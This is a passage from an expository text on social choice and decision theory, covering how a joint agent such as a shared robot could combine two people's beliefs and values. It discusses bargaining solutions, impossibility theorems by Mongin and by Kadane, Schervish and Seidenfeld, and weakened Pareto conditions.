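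A common scale can also leave someone worse off than having no joint agent at all. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of how agents who can't communicate might still cooperate, gives an example. If each of two parties acts for itself, both get 0. If the first makes a concession, it gets −1 and the second gets 3. Each party's utilities span 4 units over the possible outcomes, so rescaling them from 0 to 1 doesn't change the exchange rate between them. The concession raises the total, so the joint agent makes it. The study uses this example to criticise a scale based on the variance of each party's utilities, which William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord had defended in 2020 as a way to equalise voting power. Both scales give the same result, and a first party that foresees it has no reason to agree to the joint agent.

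### Weights from outside options

An *outside option* is what an agent can expect if there is no agreement. Two people considering a shared robot, for example, might each buy their own instead. Critch (2017) argues in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if sharing isn't attractive enough to both parties, nobody will build the shared robot, so it doesn't matter whose values it ought to serve.

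Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, starts from the outside options and asks what two rational people would agree on. Write d_A and d_B for the utilities of Alice's and Bob's outside options, and x and y for their expected utilities under a deal. Among the deals that leave neither of them below their outside option, the *Nash solution* is the one that maximises the product of their gains:

(x − d_A) · (y − d_B)

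The rule doesn't require the agents' utilities to share a common unit. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal still has the largest product. Adding a constant to his utilities doesn't change the result either, because the constant cancels when his gain is calculated.

Nash showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The deal is Pareto-optimal.
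- If the situation is symmetric, both gain equally.
- Changing the zero or unit of anyone's utility doesn't change the deal.
- If some options disappear but the agreed deal is still available, it remains the solution.

The proof for two people starts by setting both outside options at 0 and choosing units in which the deal with the largest product of gains is the point (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of it into (1, 1) would push the product above 1. We can therefore add imaginary options until the region is symmetric, without letting any total exceed 2. The first two conditions make (1, 1) the solution for this larger region, and the fourth keeps it the solution after we remove the imaginary options.

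The proof also yields the weights. In the rescaled units, (1, 1) has the highest plain sum. In the original units, each person's weight is therefore proportional to 1 divided by that person's gain. Such weights exist for other bargaining rules too, since Critch shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. (If their beliefs differ, the weights in force later change with what the machine observes.)

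### Dividing a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that divides a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, giving her everything scores 30w, giving him everything scores 30(1 − w), and splitting the cake scores 20. The robot splits the cake for any w between 1/3 and 2/3.

If both outside options are worth 0, the Nash solution is also an even split, with a product of gains of 20 · 20 = 400. Now suppose that if Alice and Bob can't agree, a neighbour will give Alice some cake worth 16 to her. An even split still gives Alice 4 more than the neighbour's offer, but the product falls to 4 · 20 = 80.

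A lottery does better. Suppose Alice gets the whole cake with probability q and they split it otherwise. Her expected utility is 20 + 10q and Bob's is 20 − 20q, so the product of their gains is

(4 + 10q) · (20 − 20q)

The product of their gains is largest at q = 0.3, where Alice expects 23 and Bob expects 14. Their gains are then 7 and 14, and the product is 98. The weights are in the ratio 1/7 to 1/14, so Alice's weight is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

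These weights don't fully describe the deal. At 2/3, the even split, the whole cake for Alice, and every lottery between them all score 20. A robot given only the weights could choose any of these, so the couple must also tell it to use a probability of 0.3.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's fourth condition has drawn the most criticism, and the example of the evenings out shows why. Suppose the couple's outside option is an evening at home, worth 0 to each, and karaoke is no longer on offer. The Nash solution is the film, which gives each of them 0.6. Then a concert worth 1 to Alice and 0.55 to Bob comes to town. The product of their values is 0.55 for the concert and 0.36 for the film, so the Nash solution becomes the concert. Bob's value drops from 0.6 to 0.55, even though the couple have more to choose from and lotteries between the concert and the match could make both better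 off than the film did.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace the fourth condition. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states their version: if new options appear and the best that the other person could hope for stays the same, you must not end up worse off. Write m_A and m_B for the most that Alice and Bob could each get from a deal that the other would still accept. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the Pareto-optimal deal at which both get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

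(x − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (y − d_B) / (m_B − d_B)

With the concert available, this rule selects a lottery with a 69% chance of the concert and a 31% chance of the match, which is worth 0.69 to each. With the cake and the neighbour's offer, Alice could get at most 30. Bob could get at most 22, because any deal must leave Alice with at least 16. The rule gives each of them 56% of their greatest possible gain. Alice gets the whole cake with probability 0.384 and expects 23.84, while Bob expects 12.32. Her implied weight is again 2/3.

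*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* prefers Nash's rule, partly because models of actual haggling support it. In one model, two people take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is some chance that talks break down. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. Neither rule is obviously fairer. Someone who thinks a person with better prospects should get more from a deal will prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, but that is a further moral judgement that the formula doesn't justify.

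### Power, bluffs and threats

Alice's weight of 2/3 measures her bargaining power, not what she deserves. The cake calculation doesn't depend on who baked the cake or who is hungrier. Alice's share rises because she loses less by walking away. Under Nash's rule, an outside option worth up to 10 has no effect. For each unit above 10, Alice gains half a unit and Bob loses a whole one.

Attitudes to risk also affect the result. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the EU wants low. If both utilities are linear in the tariff, Nash's rule sets it at 1/2. If the country's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, meaning it is more cautious about risk, the tariff falls to 1/3 under Nash's rule and to 0.38 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The cautious party does worse because it has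 more to fear from a breakdown in negotiations. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that, under Nash's rule, each side does best by pretending to be as unworried by risk as it plausibly can.

Lying about outside options is even simpler. If Alice has no offer but convinces Bob that she has one worth 16, she expects 23 instead of 20. If she convinces him that it is worth 28, she expects 29 and he expects 2. Bob can bluff too. If both claim 16, the bluffs cancel out and they split the cake. If both claim 24, no deal satisfies both claims, and they may end up with nothing. Nash excluded bluffs about preferences by assuming that each person fully knows the other's tastes. A real couple would have to ask for evidence, such as the neighbour's offer in writing. Even then, Alice has a reason to work to get offers she will never accept.

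She might also try to make Bob's outside option worse. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes a game in which two parties get 3 each without a deal and 4 each under Nash's rule. The second party can commit to an action that, if talks fail, lowers its own payoff to 2 and the first party's to −3. If gains are measured from this threatened outcome, Nash's rule gives the second party 4.75 and the first 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get with neither a deal nor a threat. The paper suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion, and so should not measure their gains from the threatened outcome. They then have to agree on what would have happened without the threat, which can be as hard to settle as the weights.

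Bargaining suits parties who can walk away, since both gain from any deal it selects. It is harder to defend when one of them has no good alternative, because that person's weakness becomes part of the robot's values. Adding utilities on a common scale keeps bargaining power out of the weights, but the scale's endpoints are partly arbitrary and the result may leave someone worse off than with no deal. The couple can combine the two methods by adding utilities this way and ruling out any deal that leaves either of them below their outside option. With the cake and the neighbour's offer, this gives an even split. Alice's offer of 16 protects her from getting less than 16, but it doesn't increase her share. She would gain from bluffing only if she claimed an offer worth more than 20.

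## Why no joint set of beliefs and values exists when both differ

So far Alice and Bob have agreed about the probabilities, and a common scale or a bargain could settle how much each of them counts. Suppose the robot now plans an evening for the day after a local election. Alice gives the mayor a 0.6 probability of winning, and Bob gives 0.2. As before, each assigns a utility of 1 to their own favourite (opera for Alice, football for Bob), 0 to the other's and 0.6 to the film. Neither thinks the election result makes any of these evenings better or worse. The robot can let its booking depend on the result and can also book by lottery, so an act assigns a lottery over the three evenings to each result.

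### One state at a time

Acts that pay lotteries can be mixed just as lotteries can, so Harsanyi's proof carries over, and a coherent robot that satisfies either Pareto condition must again maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities. Each partner's own probabilities now enter the sum, so an outcome x in state s counts for the robot as

a · p_A(s) · u_A(x) + b · p_B(s) · u_B(x)

With both weights at 1, the evenings count as follows.

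| Evening | If the mayor wins | If the mayor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Football match | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Film | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The robot prefers the opera if the mayor wins and the match if the mayor loses, although the election doesn't affect how much either partner likes each event. This suits the couple well enough, because each gets their favourite evening in the case they consider more likely. Alice expects a utility of 0.6 from the plan and Bob expects 0.8. But a coherent agent can't have these preferences, because its utility for an opera has to be the same in every state. A joint agent with *state-dependent utility* could have them, but then we could no longer infer its beliefs from its choices.

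Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If Alice's utility has weight a and Bob's has weight b, their utilities count in the ratio 3a : b if the mayor wins and a : 2b if the mayor loses. For any positive a and b, Alice counts six times as much relative to Bob in the first case as in the second. One utility function can serve in every state s only if the ratio a · p_A(s) : b · p_B(s) is constant. It is constant if one weight is zero. If both weights are positive, Alice's probability for each state must be the same multiple of Bob's. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that multiple is 1, so Alice and Bob must have the same beliefs.

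Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a proof that works for any number of agents. For two, pick some outcome and set everyone's utility for it at 0. If the robot is coherent, with probabilities p and utilities u, then p(s) · u(x) must equal the weighted sum above. Adding up over all states gives u(x) = a · u_A(x) + b · u_B(x). Putting this back into the equation for a single state gives

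a · [p(s) − p_A(s)] · u_A(x) + b · [p(s) − p_B(s)] · u_B(x) = 0

We can choose an x that Bob finds exactly as good as the zero outcome but Alice doesn't. The second term then vanishes, so either a is zero or the robot has Alice's probabilities. By the same argument with an x that matters only to Bob, either b is zero or the robot has Bob's probabilities.

The evenings out provide such choices. Consider a ticket that gives a 60% chance of the match and a 40% chance of the opera. It is worth 0.6 to Bob, the same as the film, but only 0.4 to Alice. Let the robot choose between two plans:

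- the film if the mayor wins, and the ticket otherwise;
- the film if a roulette wheel comes up with known probability q, and the ticket otherwise.

Bob is indifferent between relying on the election and relying on the wheel. Alice prefers the election if q is below 0.6 and the wheel if q is above 0.6. By the strong Pareto condition, the robot must follow her, so its probability that the mayor wins has to be 0.6. A ticket with the chances reversed matters only to Bob, and the same argument requires the robot's probability to be 0.2. The robot has to adopt each partner's beliefs on questions that only that partner cares about, but it can't assign two different probabilities to the same event.

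### Shared values and opposed values

The argument fails if no choice matters to only one partner, which happens if Bob's utilities are simply Alice's on another scale. If they share the same values, the changing ratio does no harm, because there is nothing to trade off between them. The robot keeps those values and pools the beliefs linearly, as in the umbrella example:

p(s) = [a · p_A(s) + b · p_B(s)] / (a + b)

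The scale can also be upside down. If Alice and Bob are dividing a fixed sum of money and each cares only about their own share, every pound that one gains is a pound lost to the other. With u_B = −u_A, an outcome counts as [a · p_A(s) − b · p_B(s)] · u_A(x). If a is larger than b, the robot has Alice's values, and its probabilities are

p(s) = p_A(s) + b/(a − b) · [p_A(s) − p_B(s)]

The robot starts from Alice's belief and moves away from Bob's. Alice and Bob both want to make the earlier £10 bet on rain because Alice gives rain a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.2. A robot with Alice's values and the average probability, 0.4, would expect her to lose £2 and would refuse. With weights of 3 and 1, the robot's probability of rain is instead 0.8, so it expects her to gain £6 and accepts.

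This robot satisfies even the strong Pareto condition, but it is hardly a compromise, because it has Alice's values and is more confident of rain than she is. There are also limits on the weights. If a is exactly twice b, the robot is certain of rain, and if a is larger than b but less than twice b, the formula gives dry weather a negative probability. Weights that favour Bob strongly enough produce a robot with his values and a probability of rain below 0.2.

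### Dick and Jane

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld proved the theorem for two agents in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989, reprinted 2012). They ask whether the beliefs and values of several coherent agents can be combined into those of a single coherent agent, and illustrate the difficulty with two agents, Dick and Jane.

Dick and Jane agree on the best outcome, with utility 1, and the worst, with utility 0. They disagree about how likely some event E is and about the utility of an outcome r in between. Dick gives E a probability of 0.1 and r a utility of 0.1. Jane gives E a probability of 0.3 and r a utility of 0.4. The natural compromise is halfway, with a probability of 0.2 for E and a utility of 0.25 for r.

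Here are two acts they might consider. Where a chance in the table fails to come up, they get the worst outcome.

| Act | If E happens | If E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| F | 80% chance of r | 4% chance of the best outcome |
| G | 21% chance of the best outcome | 20% chance of r |

For an agent who gives E a probability of p and r a utility of u, the expected utility of F minus that of G is

p · (0.8u − 0.21) + (1 − p) · (0.04 − 0.2u) = (p − 0.2)(u − 0.25) − 0.01

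Dick is below the halfway point on both numbers, so he multiplies −0.1 by −0.15 and gets 0.015. Jane is above it on both, so she multiplies 0.1 by 0.15 and also gets 0.015. After subtracting 0.01, each prefers F by 0.005. Both brackets are zero for the compromise agent, so it prefers G by 0.01. It therefore chooses the act that both Dick and Jane consider worse, which violates the weak Pareto condition.

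No other compromise does better. We can see why by multiplying out the formula, which gives a constant plus multiples of p, u and p · u. The difference between any two acts built from E and these three outcomes has the same form. We can therefore represent each agent by the point (p, u, p · u) in space. Dick is at (0.1, 0.1, 0.01) and Jane is at (0.3, 0.4, 0.12).

To respect every preference Dick and Jane share, the joint agent's point must be on the line segment between Dick's and Jane's. If it isn't, some plane separates it from both of theirs, and any such plane corresponds to a pair of acts that Dick and Jane rank one way and the joint agent ranks the other way. Being on the segment means that all three of the joint agent's coordinates are averages of Dick's and Jane's with the same weights. Halfway along, the first two coordinates are 0.2 and 0.25, and the third is 0.065. But the joint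 agent's third coordinate has to be the product of its first two, which is only 0.05.

In general, at a fraction t of the way from Dick to Jane, the mismatch is

t · (1 − t) · (difference in p) · (difference in u)

It is zero at the two ends, where the joint agent is a copy of Dick or of Jane. Everywhere else it is zero only if Dick and Jane have the same p or the same u. If they share p, the whole segment is available and the joint agent can average their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they share u, it can average their probabilities. But if they differ in both, only the two autocratic solutions satisfy the weak Pareto condition.

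The strong condition also rules out a compromise that copies one agent. Suppose Dick is indifferent between a prize if E happens and the same prize on a 10% spin of a roulette wheel, while Jane prefers to bet on E. The compromise must then prefer to bet on E, but a copy of Dick would be indifferent. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* extends the theorem to agents whose utilities vary with the state, and finds that a compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

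### How much disagreement it takes

Any difference, however small, rules out a joint set of beliefs and values, provided that the agents differ in both. Suppose two partners give an event probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 and an outcome utilities of 0.50 and 0.51. A compromise agent halfway between them uses 0.505 for each. Its probability times its utility differs from the average of the partners' products by only 0.000025, but any nonzero gap means that it ranks some pair of acts in the opposite order from both partners.

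The theorem proves that violations of the Pareto condition exist, but small differences between the agents can't cause large losses in a single choice. With one event and three outcomes, a halfway compromise can overrule a shared preference only if the average margin by which the two agents hold it is less than twice the mismatch. That limit is 0.03 for Dick and Jane and 0.00005 for the partners who nearly agree, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The partners could reasonably accept a joint agent that sometimes violates the condition by so little.

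Nor do the two agents have to be on opposite sides of any obvious question. Suppose Alice gives the mayor a 0.62 probability of winning and Bob gives 0.60, so both expect a win. Combine the election with a roulette wheel that has an 82% chance of coming up. Alice gives "the mayor wins and the wheel comes up" a probability of 0.51, and Bob gives it 0.49. Now let them compare two bookings:

- the opera if both things happen, and the match otherwise;
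- the match if both things happen, and the opera otherwise.

Alice prefers the first option because she likes opera and thinks the combined event is slightly more likely than not. Bob prefers it because he likes football and thinks the event is slightly less likely than not. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses an example of this form to define *spurious unanimity*, which is agreement on what to do that rests on conflicting beliefs and values. He shows that under Savage's axioms such cases arise whenever two agents have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order.

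The robot shares the couple's preference only if, like one of them, it either favours the opera and considers the event likely or favours the match and considers the event unlikely. If it values the two evenings equally or gives the event a probability of exactly one half, it is indifferent between the bookings.

### From a bad rule to no rule

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described the problem in 1968, using a panel of experts who advise a neutral decision-maker. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* gives a version with numbers. Two experts consider options X and Y, whose results depend on which of two states is actual.

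| | Probability of state 1 | X in state 1 | X in state 2 | Y in state 1 | Y in state 2 | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Expert 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average of both | 0.45 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Both experts prefer Y, but a decision-maker who averages their probabilities and their utilities prefers X. Giving one expert's utilities more weight doesn't change this, because with a probability of 0.45 for state 1, X beats Y under either expert's utilities and so under any weighted average of them.

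Raiffa's example counts against one rule, and someone might hope to find a better one. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, ruled out a whole class. They considered procedures that take in everyone's probabilities and utilities and produce a set of probabilities and a set of utilities for the group. They required three things of such a procedure:

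- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values.
- If the members agree in their beliefs, the group adopts those beliefs.
- The group's decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

The only procedures that qualify are dictatorial about beliefs, so the group takes its probabilities from one member.

This does not rule out a joint agent for Alice and Bob. A procedure has to work for every combination of beliefs and values that a group might have, but the couple need only one joint agent for their own beliefs and values. They might also drop the requirement to treat beliefs and values separately. For example, the robot could give more weight to the forecast of whoever has more at stake, so its beliefs would depend partly on the couple's values.

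Kadane and colleagues' theorem closes both of these gaps. It applies to a single pair of agents with fixed beliefs and values, and covers every probability function and utility function the joint agent could have, however they were chosen. It doesn't require beliefs and values to be combined separately, and it has no extra condition for preserving agreement about probabilities. Even so, only the two autocratic solutions satisfy the weak Pareto condition. The theorem also determines the joint agent's values along with its beliefs, while Hylland and Zeckhauser's result concerns dictatorship over beliefs.

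In a theorem about a single pair of agents with fixed beliefs and values, calling one agent a "dictator" means only that the joint agent's probabilities or utilities match that agent's. The word has a stronger meaning in Hylland and Zeckhauser's setting, where the group would follow the dictator's forecast even if everyone's opinions changed. In the weaker sense, Alice might be the "dictator" of a robot that someone else programmed without asking her, because its probabilities or utilities match hers.

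Being able to compare Alice's utility with Bob's doesn't remove the impossibility. The derivation allowed a and b to take any values, so it already covers a couple who know exactly how many units of Bob's utility are worth one of Alice's. That knowledge would fix a and b, but the weight on Alice's utility relative to Bob's would still be six times as large if the mayor won as if the mayor lost. Comparisons help more with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which allowed only rankings and no comparisons between people. Metschl recalls that theorists softened Arrow's result by lifting this restriction.

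### More than two agents

Mongin's 1995 theorem covers any number of agents in Savage's framework. His later example of an insurer shows why one might start from preferences alone. The insurer consults a panel of experts about a new policy but doesn't know how to find out their probabilities, so he can only ask which version of the policy each expert prefers and try to combine the answers into his own ranking.

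According to Mongin, such a ranking should satisfy the same axioms as the experts' rankings, in this case Savage's, and the weak or strong Pareto principle. Savage's framework has no lotteries to mix, so the geometric proof needs a substitute for them. Mongin uses Savage's assumption that events can be divided. An agent can split an event such as rain into finer events that have any desired share of its probability, and prizes that depend on these finer events replace the lotteries.

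*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) also requires some technical conditions. *Minimum agreement* means there are two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, which excludes agents with exactly opposed values. *Affine independence* of the utilities means nobody's utility function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant, where the weights may be negative. If lotteries are available, this holds exactly when each agent has some choice that matters to them and to nobody else. The probabilities are independent if nobody's probability function is a weighted combination of the others'.

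| Condition on the agents | Weak Pareto condition | Strong Pareto condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent utilities | The joint agent has one agent's probabilities | Impossible unless all agents have the same probabilities |
| Independent probabilities | The joint agent has one agent's utilities | Impossible unless all agents have the same utilities |
| Both | The joint agent has one agent's probabilities and utilities | Impossible |

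The entries in the first row follow from the same equation as before, with one term for each agent. A choice that matters only to Carol, for example, shows that either her weight is zero or the robot has her probabilities. So everyone with a positive weight must have the robot's beliefs, which means the robot can combine the values of a faction whose members share beliefs. If Alice and Carol both give the mayor a 0.6 probability of winning and Bob gives 0.2, the robot can adopt 0.6 and add up Alice's and Carol's utilities, but it has to ignore Bob's. With independent probabilities, the faction consists of people who share values, and the robot can pool their beliefs.

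Without independence, three agents can sometimes find a real compromise. Suppose Carol just wants the other two to enjoy themselves, so her utility is always the sum of theirs. Alice, Bob and Carol give the mayor probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Let their weights be 1, 3 and 1. The opera is worth 1 to Alice, 0 to Bob and 1 to Carol, so it counts as

- 1 · 0.4 · 1 + 3 · 0.5 · 0 + 1 · 0.7 · 1 = 1.1 if the mayor wins;
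- 1 · 0.6 · 1 + 3 · 0.5 · 0 + 1 · 0.3 · 1 = 0.9 if the mayor loses.

The match counts as 2.2 and 1.8, and the film as 1.98 and 1.62. All three pairs are in the ratio 55 to 45, so the robot is coherent, with a probability of 0.55 that the mayor wins and utilities of 2 for the opera, 4 for the match and 3.6 for the film. It also satisfies the strong Pareto condition, because all the weights are positive, even though no two of the three people share either beliefs or values.

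The compromise works because Carol's utility and beliefs together offset the disagreement between Alice and Bob. But the three can't choose the weights based on fairness. Equal weights would work only if Alice and Bob had the same probabilities. If the group wanted the robot's probability to be 0.6 instead of 0.55, the weights would have to be in the ratio 1:2:2.

Compromises like this are possible only when both the utilities and the probabilities are dependent, since either kind of independence leads to some form of dictatorship. Three people's probabilities are always dependent if there are only two states, and their utilities are always dependent if there are only three outcomes. With many states and outcomes, both would be dependent only by coincidence.

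Two agents can't avoid the impossibility this way. Their probabilities are dependent only if they are identical, and their utilities only if the agents have the same values or exactly opposed ones, as Mongin shows in a separate result for pairs. Adding or removing states or outcomes makes no difference as long as Alice and Bob still disagree in both their beliefs and their values.

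## Respecting only some unanimous preferences

If Alice and Bob differ in both beliefs and values, a coherent robot can't follow every preference they share unless it copies one of them. According to Mongin, most writers would rather weaken the Pareto condition than let the robot be incoherent. They then have to say which shared preferences the robot may ignore, and why.

### Agreement without shared reasons

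Mongin's own argument against the full condition, which he wrote in 1997 and published almost twenty years later, doesn't rely on the impossibility theorem. It has three premises:

- A joint agent should have reasons for ranking one option above another.
- The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
- The joint agent may draw only on the individuals' preferences and on their reasons for them.

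So the robot's only possible reasons for sharing a unanimous preference are the individuals' own. If Alice and Bob have the same reasons, the robot can adopt them along with the preference. If their unanimity is spurious, their reasons conflict, and the robot would need a principle for choosing between them, which the third premise rules out. It therefore has no reason to share their preference or to hold the opposite one.

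Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, and welcome this. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it. Mongin claims the organisation should give this unanimity no weight.

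The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Mongin supports it by separating preference from welfare, since a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better for him. That is a good argument for an official who wants to know what would benefit a country, but it is less persuasive for a robot that works for two people, because they may regard their preferences as instructions.

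The argument also leads to conclusions that many people would reject. In a second version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect, the other wants only the second, and each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't. Mongin concludes that this agreement shouldn't count either. Suppose Alice wants to book a hotel for its pool despite its noisy restaurant, and Bob wants to book it for the restaurant despite the pool. By the same reasoning, their robot has no reason to book the hotel they both want. It seems better to limit the argument to conflicting beliefs, where at least one person has misjudged the odds.

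### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example of that kind. Two gentlemen may fight a duel, and either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Even at 85%, the duel's expected utility is 0.85 · 1 − 0.15 · 5 = 0.10 for each, so both want to fight.

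A joint agent that gives the two men equal weight prefers no duel, whatever it believes about their marksmanship, because the average of their utilities is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins. A joint agent with unequal weights also ranks neither result above no duel, unless one man has more than five sixths of the weight. If the men shared any one forecast, at least one of them would back out.

The full Pareto condition nevertheless requires the joint agent to favour the duel. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that it should be stopped.

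### The case for the full condition

Both gentlemen consent, and each expects to gain. Anyone who overrules them has to use a forecast that neither accepts to tell both that they are wrong about what is good for them. Alice and Bob's robot has no information of its own about the weather, so it is hard to see why its average of their forecasts should override a choice that both forecasts support.

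Mongin replies that consent is different from preference. Voters may, for tactical reasons, unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least. Their consent gives the winner the right to govern, but it doesn't show that anyone should rank that candidate first. Likewise, the gentlemen's consent may be a reason to let them fight without being a reason for a third party to think the duel is a good idea. This answer works for an observer, but less well for a joint agent, whose ranking determines what happens.

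A more technical defence is that, if utilities can vary with the state, the gentlemen's choices don't show that their beliefs conflict. Each might think he has an even chance of being the better shot, but care 1.7 times as much about what happens if he is and 0.3 times as much if he isn't. He would make the same choices, but the two men would have the same beliefs and their agreement wouldn't be spurious. So anyone who wants to discount spurious agreements needs to know more about people than their choices.

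Partly for this reason, the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject the strategy of weakening the Pareto condition, as Pivato and Tchouante (2022) report in a draft of *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. Sprumont keeps the full condition and works only with people's preferences among acts. As a result, the joint agent no longer maximises expected utility.

### Agreement about the odds

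Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the joint agent coherent and apply the Pareto condition only to acts for which all the individuals give the same probability to each possible outcome, even if they disagree about everything else. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, if everyone is indifferent between two such acts, so is the joint agent.

They prove that a coherent joint agent satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant, and its probability function is a weighted sum of their probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Further conditions of the kind Harsanyi and Mongin used rule out negative weights.

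The first part is Harsanyi's theorem, since acts with agreed odds are just lotteries. The second part is more surprising, because the condition doesn't cover disputed events. The proof begins with events to which Alice and Bob both give a probability of 1/2. Both are indifferent between winning a prize if such an event happens and winning it if it doesn't, so the robot must be indifferent too and give the event the same probability.

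Suppose Alice gives each of two events E and F a probability of 0.6, and Bob gives each 0.2, but the robot gives E 0.4 and F 0.5. As in Savage's framework, events are finely divisible, so there is a third event whose probability is halfway between those of E and not-F for Alice, Bob and the robot. That probability is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 for Alice, (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 for Bob, and (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 for the robot, which contradicts the first step. The robot's probability for any event must therefore depend only on Alice's and Bob's probabilities for that event. This dependence has to be linear, because when Alice's and Bob's probabilities for an event are each halfway between their probabilities for two others, the robot's must be too.

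The theorem doesn't link the weights on beliefs to the weights on values. Alice's beliefs could get most of the weight because she follows the news, while her values and Bob's get equal weight.

The robot that books the couple's evening weights both partners equally, so it gives the mayor a 0.4 probability of winning. It values the film at 1.2 and the opera and the match at 1 each, so it books the film whatever the election result. If Alice's probability for the mayor rises from 0.6 to 0.65, both partners would prefer to see the opera if the mayor wins and the match if the mayor loses. Alice expects 0.65 from that plan and Bob expects 0.8, while each expects 0.6 from the film. The robot still books the film, because the plan gives a total of only 1 under either result. The couple give up a plan that each of them prefers, given their own beliefs and values, in exchange for a robot with definite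 beliefs and values.

### A belief that would satisfy everyone

The restricted condition ignores many sensible agreements. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives an example in which Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose a $1 million investment if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but isn't willing to bear the risk. Barry, an investor, gives it only a 30% chance. He puts up the money in return for half of the profit and expects to gain 0.3 · 5 − 0.7 · 1 = $0.8 million. The restricted condition doesn't apply because the two disagree about the odds. But their deal doesn't depend on that disagreement, since both would still want it if they shared either forecast.

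Two people bet a dollar against each other on whether next year's oil price will be above $100. The one betting that it will gives this a probability of 2/3, and the other gives it 1/3. Both expect to gain, but no single probability would make both of them want the bet.

The paper's criterion separates these cases. One option *no-betting-Pareto dominates* another if it meets two requirements:

- Everyone whom the choice affects strictly prefers it, by their own beliefs.
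- There is some single probability function under which all of them would still strictly prefer it.

The duel fails the second requirement because one man prefers to fight only if his probability of winning is above 5/6, and the other only if that probability is below 1/6. The opera-or-match plan also fails because Alice prefers it to the film only if the mayor's chance is above 0.6, and Bob only if that chance is below 0.4.

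The criterion is easy to apply because nobody has to know what the parties believe. In the paper's example, a pension fund and an investment bank want to trade. A regulator could ask them to produce one forecast under which both would gain, given utility functions the regulator fixed in advance. Under the 2004 condition, by contrast, someone has to establish that the parties agree on the relevant probabilities.

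One problem is that the shared forecast need not resemble anyone's actual beliefs. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income, which they can exchange for a venture that pays Abigail 3 and Bart 0 in state 1, Abigail 0 and Bart 3 in state 2, and each of them 4 in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. Both want the venture, and both would still want it if they thought the three states equally likely, so it passes the test even though neither believes state 3 is possible. Almost any wager would pass if someone added a far-fetched state in which it brings everyone eternal bliss. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this by considering only forecasts that are averages of the parties' own. The 2013 paper defends allowing other forecasts on the grounds that if some of the parties must be wrong, they may all be wrong.

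No-betting dominance also ranks only some pairs of options, so it doesn't by itself yield a joint agent. The robot with averaged beliefs and values doesn't always respect it either. Suppose a picnic is worth 1 to Alice and 1 to Bob if it stays dry, and −4 to Alice and −0.1 to Bob if it rains. Staying at home is worth 0 to each. Alice gives dry weather a probability of 0.9, so the picnic's expected value to her is 0.5. Bob gives it 0.2, so the picnic's expected value to him is 0.12. Both want the picnic, and both would still want it if they shared Alice's forecast. But the robot gives dry weather a probability of 0.55 and calculates a total expected value of 0.55 · 2 − 0.45 · 4.1 = −0.745, so it keeps them at home.

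### Pooling before or after the evidence

A robot that pools beliefs linearly has another problem when it learns something. Suppose Alice gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and Bob gives it 0.8. They then see evidence that had a 0.8 chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes's rule, a coherent agent multiplies its probability for each possibility by the chance of the evidence under it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For Alice, the products are 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, so her new probability is 0.5. For Bob they are 0.64 and 0.04, so his is 0.94.

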